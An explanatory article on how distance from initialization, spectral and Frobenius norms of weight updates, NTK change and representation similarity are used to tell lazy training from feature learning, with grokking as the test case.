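# Distance from initialization and the spectrum of weight updates as signs of feature learning

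## What the measurements are and what they are meant to decide

Distance from initialization and the spectrum of weight updates both compare a neural network's weights at some point in training with their values before training. Researchers use these measurements to find out whether training has built new internal features or whether the network fits its data by recombining features its random starting weights already provided. Training error can reach zero in either case, so the two cases cannot be told apart from the error curve alone.

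Each layer of an ordinary network takes a vector h (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a weight matrix W (a table of adjustable numbers), and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting vector is that layer's hidden representation of the network's input, and a feature is a property of the input that this representation encodes.

Training starts from random initialization: a program fills W with independent random numbers, usually from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. One common recipe, LeCun initialization, gives every entry the variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Gradient descent then changes W in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a handful of examples. Training programs usually save copies of the weights along the way, and these copies are the checkpoints. Subtracting the initial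 matrix from a later checkpoint gives the accumulated update,

ΔW = W_t − W_0,

where t counts the steps. For a fine-tuned model (an existing model that someone has trained further), W_0 is the matrix of the base model. The literature is not uniform about the symbol. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, and Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, mostly write ΔW for the change in a single step, which is only one of the many small changes that add up to the accumulated update.

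### Singular values and the two norms

A layer of moderate size has a million weights, so ΔW needs a summary. One such summary is the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength.

Take the matrix A with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). Multiplying it by the vector v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, gives (10, 0). Multiplying it by v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), which also has length 1 and stands at a right angle to v₁, gives (0, 5). So A turns v₁ into the direction u₁ = (1, 0) and stretches it tenfold, and it turns v₂ into u₂ = (0, 1) and stretches it fivefold. The strengths 10 and 5 are the singular values. The input directions v are the right singular vectors and the output directions u are the left singular vectors. In symbols,

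A = 10 u₁v₁ᵀ + 5 u₂v₂ᵀ,

where uvᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of u with an entry of v. Here the first piece has rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), the second has rows (0, 0) and (4, −3), and they add up to A. A 1024 by 1024 matrix has 1024 such pieces. By convention they run from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the first one is the leading direction.

The size of a matrix can be measured by its spectral norm or its Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 10 in the example, and is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the example that sum is 36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125, so the norm is about 11.2. The squared singular values have the same sum, 100 + 25. The two norms are close for this small matrix, but they can differ much more for large ones, because the Frobenius norm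 includes every singular value and the spectral norm only the largest. If all n singular values are equal, the Frobenius norm is √n times the spectral norm, and if only one is nonzero, the two norms are equal.

The decomposition matters for the present question because of what it implies about a layer's output. When an input h reaches a layer whose weights have changed by ΔW, the change adds ΔW h to the output, and the leading piece of that is

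σ₁ (v₁ · h) u₁,

with σ₁ the leading singular value and v₁ · h the amount of the pattern v₁ in the input. A large σ₁ therefore means that the trained layer responds to one input pattern by adding a large multiple of one output pattern. That looks very much like a new feature. But it has an effect only if real inputs contain a fair amount of v₁, and it is useful only if later layers do something with u₁. The matrix ΔW by itself holds neither fact.

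We have reason to expect v₁ to be related to the data. As Yang and colleagues point out, a plain gradient step on a single example changes W by −η g hᵀ, where η is the learning rate, h is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. That change has exactly one nonzero singular value, and its right singular vector points along h. Over many steps, changes in a common direction add up and the rest largely cancel. But every such step has this form, including steps whose direction depends on which examples happened to be sampled, so alignment with the inputs is weak evidence of learning on its own.

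### Lazy training and feature learning

The case in which no feature forms has an exact description, which starts from a first-order Taylor expansion. Write θ for all the weights of the network in one long list, θ₀ for their initial values and f(x; θ) for the output on input x. If the weights move only a little,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight at initialization. It depends on x, often in a complicated way, but training never changes it. The right-hand side is therefore a linear model whose features are fixed by the random initialization and whose coefficients, θ − θ₀, are learned in training.

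Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. A network and its linearization always follow nearly the same path at the start of training. In lazy training, the less expected case, the two paths stay close until training ends.

A network with two weights, f(x) = a·b·x, is enough to show the difference. Let x = 1 and let training raise the output by 1. If both weights start at 10, the output has to go from 100 to 101, and both weights end near 10.05, a movement of half a percent. The linearization is off by 0.0025. If both start at 0.1, the output has to go from 0.01 to 1.01, and both weights end near 1.005, about ten times their initial size. Now the linearization gives 0.19 where the true output is 1.01. Most of the output comes from the product of the two changes, which a first-order expansion leaves out. The first run is lazy and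 the second is not, and the relative distance that the weights have moved separates them cleanly. (Real networks are less obliging.)

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, expresses the same contrast in terms of examples. For a network with one output it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ),

and it says how far a small gradient step on the example x′ moves the output on x. In the two-weight network K equals (a² + b²)·x·x′. During the lazy run the factor a² + b² goes from 200 to 202. During the other run it goes from 0.02 to 2.02, roughly a hundredfold. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, whereas in a network of finite width it varies. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived the matching result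 for the weights: in the same limit, gradient descent on the network follows the Taylor expansion above.

Feature learning, also known as the rich regime, is training in which the hidden representations change substantially. Yang and colleagues count a change in a layer's representation as substantial if it is comparable in size to the representation itself, however wide the layer is. They acknowledge that other researchers mean something more by feature learning, such as learning units that a person can interpret, but argue that any reasonable definition must include their condition. The condition is not sufficient, because a representation can change a lot without becoming more useful.

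A change in a layer's representation can also come from earlier layers. Karkada splits the change into a part from the layer's own new weights, a part that earlier layers pass on through the old weights, and an interaction between the two. A matrix in the middle of a network can therefore have a small ΔW even when the network's features have changed completely.

How much the distinction matters depends on the task. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, once normally and once in the lazy regime. In the lazy regime, test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for the VGG-11 architecture and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. These gaps overstate what learned features contributed, because the lazy networks failed to fit their training data (training accuracy was 61.0% and 55.0%), which the paper attributes largely to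 poor numerical conditioning, and because a separate method with random, unlearned features had reached 84.2%.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) shows the contrast in the weights of networks trained to judge whether two inputs are the same. Rich networks developed hidden weights in parallel and opposed pairs and, given enough distinct training symbols, reached the best possible test accuracy. In lazy networks, the hidden weights stayed near initialization without forming this structure, and the networks needed far more training data to perform well.

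Lazy and rich training are the ends of a scale. Karkada finds that a network of finite width passes smoothly from one to the other as a single setting varies. The initial size of the weights strongly influences where training falls on this scale, as in the two-weight network, though Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) show in *From Lazy to Rich* that the balance of sizes between layers also matters. In their review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) judge that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Someone with a folder of checkpoints will therefore often find it more useful to ask when the features changed, and in which layer, than whether they changed at all.

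### AdamW, weight decay and grokking

Few large networks are trained with plain gradient descent. The Adam optimizer keeps a running average M of the gradient and a running average V of its square, and divides M by the square root of V, entry by entry, so that weights with small gradients and weights with large ones change at a similar rate. The momentum parameter controls how much weight M gives to past gradients. At 0.9, each step's M is nine tenths of the old M plus one tenth of the new gradient.

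Weight decay is a separate pull of every weight towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed applying it directly to the weights instead of routing it through Adam's averages, and the result is AdamW. In the notation of *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), one step is

W ← W − η ( M / (√V + ε) + λW ),

with λ the decay coefficient and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay part multiplies W by 1 − ηλ at each step, which, according to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), is the convention of the PyTorch software library. Typical values of λ differ by source: *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.01 as a frequent setting, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for language models.

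Grokking is a long delay between when a network fits its training data and when its test accuracy rises, often suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described it in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets, where test accuracy could climb from chance to perfect well after the network had overfitted. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, tied the delay to the overall norm of the weights, produced it on images, language and molecules too, and attributed how pronounced it is on algorithmic data to representation learning. Grokking is an attractive test case because something inside the network is evidently still changing after training accuracy has levelled off.

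### The question and the running example

Suppose someone computes the singular values of the weight update ΔW at every checkpoint of a training run. The largest singular value rises slowly for thousands of steps, then triples within a few hundred. The measurements are meant to show whether a feature has formed or the optimizer has only drifted, meaning that gradient noise and weight decay have moved the weights without building a new feature.

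Several things other than a feature can enlarge or distort the number. Gradient noise accumulates over many steps. Weight decay removes part of W_0, and ΔW then includes the removed part. The layer's width and the choice of norm affect how large a given change appears. Low numerical precision in training or in the saved files can lose small changes or introduce spurious ones. None of these rules out a feature, and a single jump may contain both a feature and a lot of drift.

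The following sections use one example matrix to show how large these effects are. It is 1024 by 1024, and its initial entries have standard deviation 1/32, which is LeCun initialization at this width. It has 1,048,576 entries with an average square of 1/1024, so the squares sum to about 1024 and the Frobenius norm is about 32. The spectral norm is approximately the standard deviation times the sum of the square roots of the two dimensions, a result from random matrix theory that Yang and colleagues quote. Here that is (32 + 32)/32 = 2. At initialization, the matrix leaves the length of a typical input about unchanged and at most doubles the length of any input. AdamW trains the matrix with learning rate 0.0003, weight decay 0.1 and momentum parameter 0.9, so the decay alone multiplies every weight by 0.99997 at each step. The accumulated update starts at zero, and each section adds one number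 to the example.

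## How to compute and read relative distance from initialization

Relative distance from initialization is the norm of the accumulated update divided by the norm of the initial weights. For a single matrix there are two common versions,

d_F = ‖W_t − W_0‖_F / ‖W_0‖_F  and  d₂ = ‖W_t − W_0‖₂ / ‖W_0‖₂,

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm and the subscript 2 the spectral norm. Either one takes a few lines of code. Reading the result is harder. A d_F of 3% is compatible with a layer that now responds quite differently to its inputs and with a layer that has barely changed, and the typical value falls as networks get wider.

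### The procedure

We load the initial and later checkpoints, convert both to at least 32-bit precision before subtracting, and compute d_F and d₂ separately for each weight matrix. The Frobenius norm takes one pass over the entries. For the spectral norm, a full singular value decomposition is fast enough at 1024 by 1024, but power iteration takes less compute for much larger matrices. It multiplies a random vector by ΔW and then by ΔWᵀ, rescales the result, and repeats until the stretch factor settles.

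The numerator is the norm of the difference between the current and initial weights, which can be much larger than the difference between their norms. In the running example, W_0 has Frobenius norm 32. An update of Frobenius norm 1 that is orthogonal to W_0 raises the norm of the matrix by only 0.05%, to √1025, or about 32.016, but the relative distance is 1/32, or 3.1%. A plot of the weight norm over time can therefore look flat while the weights move considerably.

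The reference must be the actual initial weights. With a fresh draw from the same distribution, d_F would be about 141% before training began, because two independent Gaussian matrices differ by √2 times the norm of either. The first saved checkpoint is also a poor substitute if it was saved after a thousand steps. For a fine-tuned model, W_0 is not random, so the percentages are not comparable with those of a network trained from scratch.

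Weight decay complicates the choice for long runs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, write the weights at step t as

W_t = (1 − ηλ)^t W_0 + (the sum of all past updates, each shrunk by the decay since it was made).

The first term shrinks during training, and late in a run this shrinkage can account for much of the distance from W_0. Also measuring the change since an intermediate checkpoint helps show which changes are recent, but that is a different quantity and needs its own label in a plot.

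Biases (the constants a layer adds to its output) usually start at zero, so computing their relative distance would mean dividing by zero. Yang and colleagues treat a bias vector of length n as an n by 1 matrix whose input is always 1, and find that a bias participates fully in feature learning if its change has a norm of order √n, meaning entries of order 1. The useful measure is therefore the typical change per entry, ‖Δb‖/√n, compared with the typical size of the numbers the bias is added to.

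For embedding matrices, relative distance needs to be computed separately for each token. In a language model, the embedding turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Its input is one-hot, meaning all zeros except for a single 1 at that token's position, so the matrix outputs one stored vector at a time. The change in a token's representation is therefore exactly the change in its stored vector. A single distance for the whole matrix can be misleading. If 1% of the tokens move by their full initial length and the rest stay put, d_F for the whole embedding is 10%, although no token moved by that amount.

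### How the output scale sets the distance

How far weights have to move depends on how strongly the output responds to them. Chizat and colleagues control this with a single constant, the output scale α. They train

F(x) = α ( f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) )

in place of f. The subtraction makes the predictor start at zero for every α. They also divide the loss by α², so that training takes about the same time at every large α.

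Suppose the labels are of size 1 and α is 1000. Then f has to change by only 0.001 to fit them. The sensitivity of f to its weights at initialization does not depend on α, so the weights need to move a distance of order 1/α. After multiplication by α, the first-order term of the Taylor expansion is of order 1, while the second-order term, which scales with the square of the movement, is of order 1/α. So as α grows, the model can still fit the labels with smaller weight changes, and the linearization gets more accurate. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for a smooth model and a fixed training time, the weights stay within order 1/α of their initial values and the scaled output stays within order 1/α of the linearized model's.

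The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x shows the size of the effect. Both weights start at 1, the input is x = 1, and the scaled output must rise by 1.

- With α = 100, the product ab has to reach 1.01. Both weights end at 1.005, a movement of 0.5%.
- With α = 1, the product has to reach 2. Both weights end at 1.41, a movement of 41%.
- With α = 0.01, the product has to reach 101. Both weights end at 10.05, a movement of about 900%.

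The first and last percentages match those from the earlier runs without α, which started at 10 and at 0.1. When the output is a product of q layers of weights, multiplying all the initial weights by c has the same effect as multiplying α by c^q. So a network has an effective output scale even if the code doesn't define one. That scale depends on the initialization, the width and any multiplier on the last layer.

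For squared error, Chizat and colleagues also give a number to check before training:

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²,

the initial error times the curvature of the output with respect to the weights, divided by the squared sensitivity. Lazy training follows if κ is far below 1, though it can occur without that. The two-weight network has κ = 0.005 when it starts at 10 and κ = 50 when it starts at 0.1.

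This kind of laziness is easy to produce in a realistic network. Chizat and colleagues raised α from 1 to 10⁷, in factors of ten, on the image classifier VGG-11. Test accuracy dropped and then levelled off, as expected if the network had begun to behave like its linearization and raising α further made no difference.

### Measured laws for distance and width

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2020), Geiger, Spigler and colleagues measured how relative distance depends on both α and width. They used fully connected networks with h units in every hidden layer and no biases. The initial weights were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and factors of 1/√h in the forward pass kept the signals at ordinary size. The training data were 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, with its ten classes merged into two. They trained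 each network by gradient descent, with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, until it classified every training image correctly by a set margin. They varied α over eleven orders of magnitude and averaged the distances over ten initializations. They computed the norm over all the network's weights at once, which makes it a Frobenius norm pooled across layers.

In the lazy regime they found

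‖w − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖ ∝ 1/(hα),

and in the feature-learning regime

‖w − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖ ∝ (√h·α)^(−b) / √h,  with b about 0.23.

The regimes meet when α is of order 1/√h. At this scale, the change in the neural tangent kernel also becomes comparable to the kernel itself. Both formulas give 1/√h at √h·α = 1.

The exponent b depends on depth, and was 0.23 for networks with five hidden layers and 0.35 for networks with two. Geiger and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. If α is very small, f has to grow enormously, and a network with L hidden layers has L + 1 weight matrices to share that growth. If each matrix grows by the (L + 1)th root of the total, b should be 1/(L + 1), which is 0.17 for five hidden layers and 0.33 for two. This is close to the measured value for two layers but only roughly matches the one for five.

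The factor 1/√h matters more because it makes the distance vanish with width even when features are changing. A hidden unit sums h inputs. Its initial weights have random signs, so their contributions largely cancel and the sum grows only as √h. The contributions from learned changes can all add in the same direction, in which case their sum grows as h. Each change therefore needs to be only 1/√h the size of an initial weight to have an equal effect on the unit. By the scaling argument in the paper, this is about how far the weights between hidden layers have moved when the features begin to change substantially. By then the output weights have moved by roughly their own initial size, but there are only h of them, compared with h² weights in each hidden matrix, so they barely affect the pooled norm. This is a good reason to compute distances layer by layer.

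No fixed cut-off in relative distance can separate the lazy and feature-learning regimes. With the constants of proportionality in the two laws set to 1 for illustration, a network of width 16 at √h·α = 10, well on the lazy side, has a relative distance of 1/(4 × 10), or 2.5%. A network of width 4096 at √h·α = 0.1, equally far on the feature-learning side, has a relative distance of 1.7/64, or 2.7%. A rule such as "under 5% is lazy" would misclassify the second network, and a lower threshold would still misclassify feature-learning networks that are wide enough.

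These exponents come from small networks trained without gradient noise, momentum or weight decay, so a run with AdamW may not reproduce them. The dependence on width is based on the counting argument above and should hold in more settings than the exact value of b. A network can perform well even if its distance from initialization is small. In the same study, fully connected networks mostly had lower test error in the lazy regime, while a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did better with feature learning.

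### The spectral condition

The vanishing is partly due to the Frobenius norm. Yang and colleagues derive conditions on the weights from conditions on the representations. Let layer ℓ have n_ℓ units. If the entries of its representation h_ℓ are of order 1, the vector has length of order √n_ℓ. Feature learning, in their sense, requires the change Δh_ℓ to have length of order √n_ℓ too.

By the definition of the spectral norm,

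‖W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}‖ ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖₂ · ‖h_{ℓ−1}‖.

The input has length √n_{ℓ−1} and the output should have length √n_ℓ. If the bound is nearly tight, the spectral norm of W_ℓ must be of order √(n_ℓ/n_{ℓ−1}). The same reasoning applies to the part of Δh_ℓ that comes from the layer's own update, which gives the spectral condition:

‖W_ℓ‖₂ and ‖ΔW_ℓ‖₂ should both be of order √(n_ℓ/n_{ℓ−1}).

For a square matrix, both should be of order 1 at every width.

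The argument depends on the bound being nearly tight. For random initial weights, it is close enough if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, because the typical stretch is then within a small constant factor of the maximum (1 versus 2 in the running example). For a plain gradient step on one example, ΔW = −η g hᵀ, the bound is exact. Applying the step to the same h gives −η g ‖h‖², whose length is ‖ΔW‖₂‖h‖, so the update is perfectly aligned with its input.

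Large batches weaken the alignment between the gradient step and the inputs only slightly. Yang and colleagues found this for single gradient steps on CIFAR-10 in networks of width 300. They also measured the steps' stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm and roughly counts the directions that account for most of a matrix. It stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches.

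The initial weights, by contrast, are spread over all directions, so their Frobenius norm grows as √n at a fixed spectral norm. Dividing the update's Frobenius norm by that of W_0 therefore introduces a factor of 1/√n that is unrelated to how much the features changed. The ratio of spectral norms does not have this factor.

Yang and colleagues tested this on networks with two hidden layers, of widths from 16 to 4096, trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars until the loss was near zero. They used two parametrizations, which are rules for how the initial weights and learning rates vary with width. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, satisfies the spectral condition. The NTK parametrization uses learning rates that shrink with width and approaches lazy training as the network grows. They compared the second hidden layer at the start and end of training:

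| Relative change from start to end | μP | NTK parametrization |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden representation | roughly constant with width | falls as 1/√n |
| Weights, spectral norm | roughly constant with width | falls as 1/√n |
| Weights, Frobenius norm | falls with width | falls with width |

The spectral row follows the representation row in both columns. The Frobenius row falls with width even where the features change equally at every width. If the accumulated update keeps a low stable rank, the Frobenius figure should fall as 1/√n under μP and as 1/n under the NTK parametrization. The laws of Geiger and colleagues give the same rates when √h·α is held fixed in the feature-learning regime and α in the lazy regime.

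The agreement is better than the theory guarantees, since the derivation only covers a number of steps that is small compared with the width, and these networks trained for 10,000 steps. Yang and colleagues write that this surprised them. The test used one small task and full-batch gradient descent, so it provides little evidence about long, noisy runs.

### The two norms in the running example

The running example has ‖W_0‖_F = 32 and ‖W_0‖₂ = 2. Suppose training adds a rank-one update whose only nonzero singular value is 1. The update's Frobenius and spectral norms are then both 1, so the relative distance is 1/32, or 3.1%, in the Frobenius norm and 1/2, or 50%, in the spectral norm.

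If we widen the layer to 4096 with the same initialization recipe, the entries have standard deviation 1/64. The Frobenius norm rises to 64, while the spectral norm stays at (64 + 64)/64 = 2. The same update now gives a relative distance of 1.6% in the Frobenius norm and 50% in the spectral norm.

The last example uses width 1024 again, with a Gaussian matrix of Frobenius norm 1 in place of the rank-one update. Its entries have standard deviation 1/1024, so its spectral norm is about (32 + 32)/1024 = 0.0625, which is 3.1% of the initial matrix's spectral norm of 2.

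| Accumulated update | Width | d_F | d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one, spectral norm 1 | 1024 | 3.1% | 50% |
| Rank one, spectral norm 1 | 4096 | 1.6% | 50% |
| Gaussian, Frobenius norm 1 | 1024 | 3.1% | 3.1% |

At width 1024, d_F is the same for the rank-one update and the Gaussian one, but d₂ is 16 times larger for the rank-one update. An input with entries of order 1 has length about 32, and W_0 maps it to an output of about the same length. If the input lies along the leading direction of the rank-one update, that update adds a vector of length 32, as long as the original output. If the input points in a random direction, either update adds a vector of length about 1, which is 3.1% of the original. So d_F gives the relative change in the layer's output for inputs unrelated to the update, and d₂ gives the relative change for the most affected input, up to a factor of 2 because W_0's maximal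 stretch is twice its typical stretch.

A large gap between d₂ and d_F suggests a concentrated update. When the two are equal, the update is spread out, but it is not necessarily noise. Shrinking W_0 by 3.1%, as weight decay alone would do, also makes both d₂ and d_F equal to 3.1%.

### Where the spectral norm loses its advantage

The case for d₂ depends on inputs aligning with updates, which may not last long in language-model training. Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-type language models of several widths with AdamW and measured, for single steps, the relative change in a layer's output divided by the relative Frobenius size of the update. In the running example, this ratio is 32, the square root of the width, for a perfectly aligned input and 1 for a random one. Yang and colleagues' argument implies the larger, width-dependent value. Kosson and colleagues found it only briefly at the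 start of training, after which the ratio fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, updates of equal relative Frobenius size changed the output by equal relative amounts, whatever the width.

They attribute the fall mainly to batch size. The change in a layer's output for one token comes partly from that token's own gradient and partly from interference by the other tokens in the batch. At width n, each interfering term is weaker than the token's own by a factor of about √n, but the random sum of these terms over a batch of B tokens grows as √B. Their batches held 1,048,576 tokens, so at width 1024 the interference would be √(1,048,576/1024), or 32, times as large as the token's own contribution if the tokens were independent. The tokens are not independent, especially early in training, when their gradients are similar and the alignment is correspondingly high.

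These measurements concern single steps. An accumulated update could still be concentrated in directions that real inputs contain, since a consistent signal adds up over steps and interference tends to cancel. But given this result, a large d₂ late in such a run does not guarantee a large change in the representation, so it is worth reporting both norms and measuring how the stored update acts on real inputs before drawing conclusions from either norm.

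### Which comparisons are valid

The safest comparison is between the same layer in two runs with the same architecture, width, parametrization and number of steps. If d₂ is 50% in one run and 5% in the other, the layer has moved further in at least one direction in the first run. A curve of d_F and d₂ over time within a single run is also informative, although gradient noise alone may cause part of any rise.

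Runs of different width can be compared directly in d₂ if both follow μP. To compare them in d_F, one can multiply d_F by √n, which gives 1.0 for both the 3.1% at width 1024 and the 1.6% at width 4096. Geiger and colleagues likewise rescale their distances by √h. This correction is appropriate only if the update is concentrated. If the update is spread out and d_F is constant across widths, the rescaled distance would appear to grow with width.

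The parametrization has to match because it affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Doubling the initial weights halves the relative distance for the same ΔW, and a different output scale changes how far the weights must move to fit the task. Comparisons between layers within one network are often misleading for the last layer, where a small relative distance can produce a large change in the output. With a single output and LeCun initialization, the last layer's weights at width 1024 form a vector of length about 1. A change of length 1/32 along the incoming representation shifts the output by 1, which is its typical initial size, but both d_F and d₂ are only 3.1%.

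The step count matters even apart from noise. Geiger and colleagues found that a network in the feature-learning regime first trains almost linearly, for a time proportional to √h·α, and only then changes its features substantially. An early checkpoint from such a run can have the same small distance as one from a run that stays lazy throughout. The learning-rate schedule should also match, because a thousand steps at twice the rate can take a network past the almost linear phase while an otherwise identical network at the lower rate is still in it.

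## How to check that the features changed, with grokking as the test case

A large spectral distance late in training is only a hint that features changed, so it needs an independent check. Researchers usually compare the network with its linearization, or measure the change in the NTK or in the hidden representations. All of these require training inputs as well as checkpoints. They can also disagree, and the long delay in grokking makes it easier to see when each one changes.

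### Training the linearized network alongside the real one

The most direct test is to train a second model, the network's first-order Taylor expansion around its initial weights, on the same batches with the same optimizer settings. If the two models' losses and held-out predictions coincide throughout training, training was lazy. If they separate, plotting them against the training step also shows when. Automatic differentiation computes the expansion's gradient term without storing a separate gradient for every example, so a step takes perhaps two or three times as much compute as an ordinary one.

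For squared error without weight decay, the end point doesn't require a training run. As Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain, gradient descent takes the linearized model to the kernel regression solution with the initial NTK: a prediction for each new input that combines the training labels according to how strongly the kernel connects the inputs. They also give the distance that lazy training needs,

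‖θ − θ₀‖² ≈ yᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the labels and K is the initial NTK on the training inputs. Suppose y has length 1 and lies along an eigenvector of K. With eigenvalue 1, the weights move a distance of 1. With eigenvalue 0.01, they move a distance of 10. So a task that the initial features represent poorly requires more movement even from a lazy network, and if the required movement is large enough, the linearization breaks down.

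A separation between the two models shows that the first-order expansion no longer holds, but not necessarily that the features have changed. Kumar and colleagues note that some losses, including cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), eventually make a nonlinear network diverge from its linearization anyway.

Agreement with the linearization can also mislead, because features can change even when training is nearly linear. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that if one layer starts with much larger weights than another, the heavier layer barely moves and training is nearly linear. For example, suppose the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x starts with a = 0.1 and b = 10, and training raises its output at x = 1 from 1 to 2. The linearization is off by only 0.0001 and the NTK changes by 0.06%, but the hidden value a doubles.

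### Measuring the change in the NTK

The NTK test computes K on a fixed set of inputs at several checkpoints and reports the relative change ‖K_t − K_0‖_F / ‖K_0‖_F. Memory is the main obstacle, because the full kernel for n examples and p outputs has np rows and np columns. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained on 2,376 examples with 97 outputs. The full kernel would have 53 billion entries and take up about 212 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. They kept only the gradient of each example's correct output and averaged the results over examples with the same label, which left a 97 by 97 matrix. This smaller matrix does not measure changes in the incorrect outputs.

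Weight decay also affects this measurement. In a ReLU network (one that replaces negative numbers with zero) with one hidden layer and no biases, shrinking every weight by 10% multiplies the whole kernel by 0.81. The relative change is then 19%, although the kernel's pattern is the same. Dividing each entry K(x, x′) by √(K(x, x)·K(x′, x′)) removes this effect.

It also helps to know whether the kernel moved towards the task. Kumar and colleagues use the alignment

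yᵀKy / (‖K‖_F ‖y‖²),

which is 1 if the kernel consists only of the label direction and close to 0 if it has almost no strength there.

The NTK can change while the hidden representations stay fixed. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, write it as a sum over layers,

K = Σ_ℓ Φ^(ℓ−1) · G^ℓ,

multiplied entry by entry. The feature kernel Φ holds the inner products between the representations of different inputs, and the gradient kernel G holds the inner products between the output's sensitivities to a layer's values. If only the output weights grow, G changes and K changes with it, but the hidden layer still represents every input as before. Graldi and colleagues also find that longer training and larger learning rates move the NTK further, so comparisons between runs should use the same step count and schedule.

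### Measuring the change in the hidden representations

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, measure the representations themselves. Let F_t be a matrix with one row per input, each row holding one layer's output at step t. They define

C_t = F_t F_tᵀ / ‖F_t‖²  and  Δ_C(t, T) = ‖C_t − C_{t+T}‖.

Each entry of C_t measures how similar the layer's outputs are for two inputs, so Δ_C measures how much these similarities changed over T steps. This test requires one forward pass over perhaps a few thousand inputs and one square matrix of that size, the least compute of any of the tests. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the representation leaves C_t unchanged, so Δ_C does not detect uniform shrinkage.

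The running example shows how a small distance from initialization can come with a large change in the similarity between outputs. Suppose two inputs of length 32 each have a quarter of their squared length along v₁ and nothing else in common. Their cosine similarity is 0.25, and the random initial matrix roughly preserves it. Adding the rank-one update of spectral norm 1, for which d_F was 3.1% and d₂ was 50%, doubles the squared length of the part of each output that comes from v₁. The similarity of the outputs rises to 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. A Gaussian update with the same Frobenius norm hardly changes the similarity. The rank-one update doesn't change it either if the inputs have no component along v₁.

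Lyle and colleagues note that the covariance doesn't capture how the network uses its nonlinearity. For ReLU networks, they therefore also record which hidden units are active on which inputs, as a table of zeros and ones, and measure how much the table changes. A weakness of this measure is that a unit hovering near zero can switch on and off without much effect on the layer's output.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, because every network of finite width changes its features at least a little, as Lyle and colleagues acknowledge. They trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 117 (the sum wraps around to zero at 117) on 20% of the possible pairs, for a million steps. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data within about a thousand steps. The learning rates that induced grokking also made the features change faster. This supports a link between grokking and feature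 change, though a higher learning rate speeds up most changes in a network, including those that aren't useful.

### Grokking as delayed feature learning

Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data almost as its linearization would and only later learns the features that generalize. What looks like memorization is then close to kernel regression with the initial NTK. They expect a delay when three conditions hold:

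- The top eigenvectors of the initial NTK, which are the patterns it fits most easily, match the labels poorly.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts in the lazy regime, so it does not learn features immediately.

Their main test case is a network with one hidden layer whose target is the square of the input's component along a single direction β. The initial kernel fits linear functions of the D-dimensional input easily (eigenvalues of order 1/D) and quadratic functions poorly (order 1/D²), so kernel regression needs about D² examples to learn the target. A network that learns features can learn it from roughly D. With 50 training examples their network failed to generalize, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalized without delay.

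The task is simple enough for Kumar and colleagues to split the test loss into parts. At first the network fitted the data with linear functions of the input, although the target has no linear part, and the test loss rose. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes over the data, the hidden weights began to line up with β and the test loss fell. The norm of the weights increased during this run, which used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, so a shrinking norm can't explain grokking in general.

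They also varied the match between labels and kernel directly, by using eigenvectors of the initial NTK as labels for random inputs. With the top eigenvector, the training and test curves fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalized.

The output scale α introduced earlier controlled how lazy the training was. Larger values lengthened the delay, and very large ones left the network with a poor final test loss, close to that of the initial kernel. Small values removed the delay. Lowering α also eliminated grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it was gone at α = 0.0001 even though the initial weights were the same size. In a one-layer Transformer that learned modular addition with AdamW, grokking was gone at α = 0.15.

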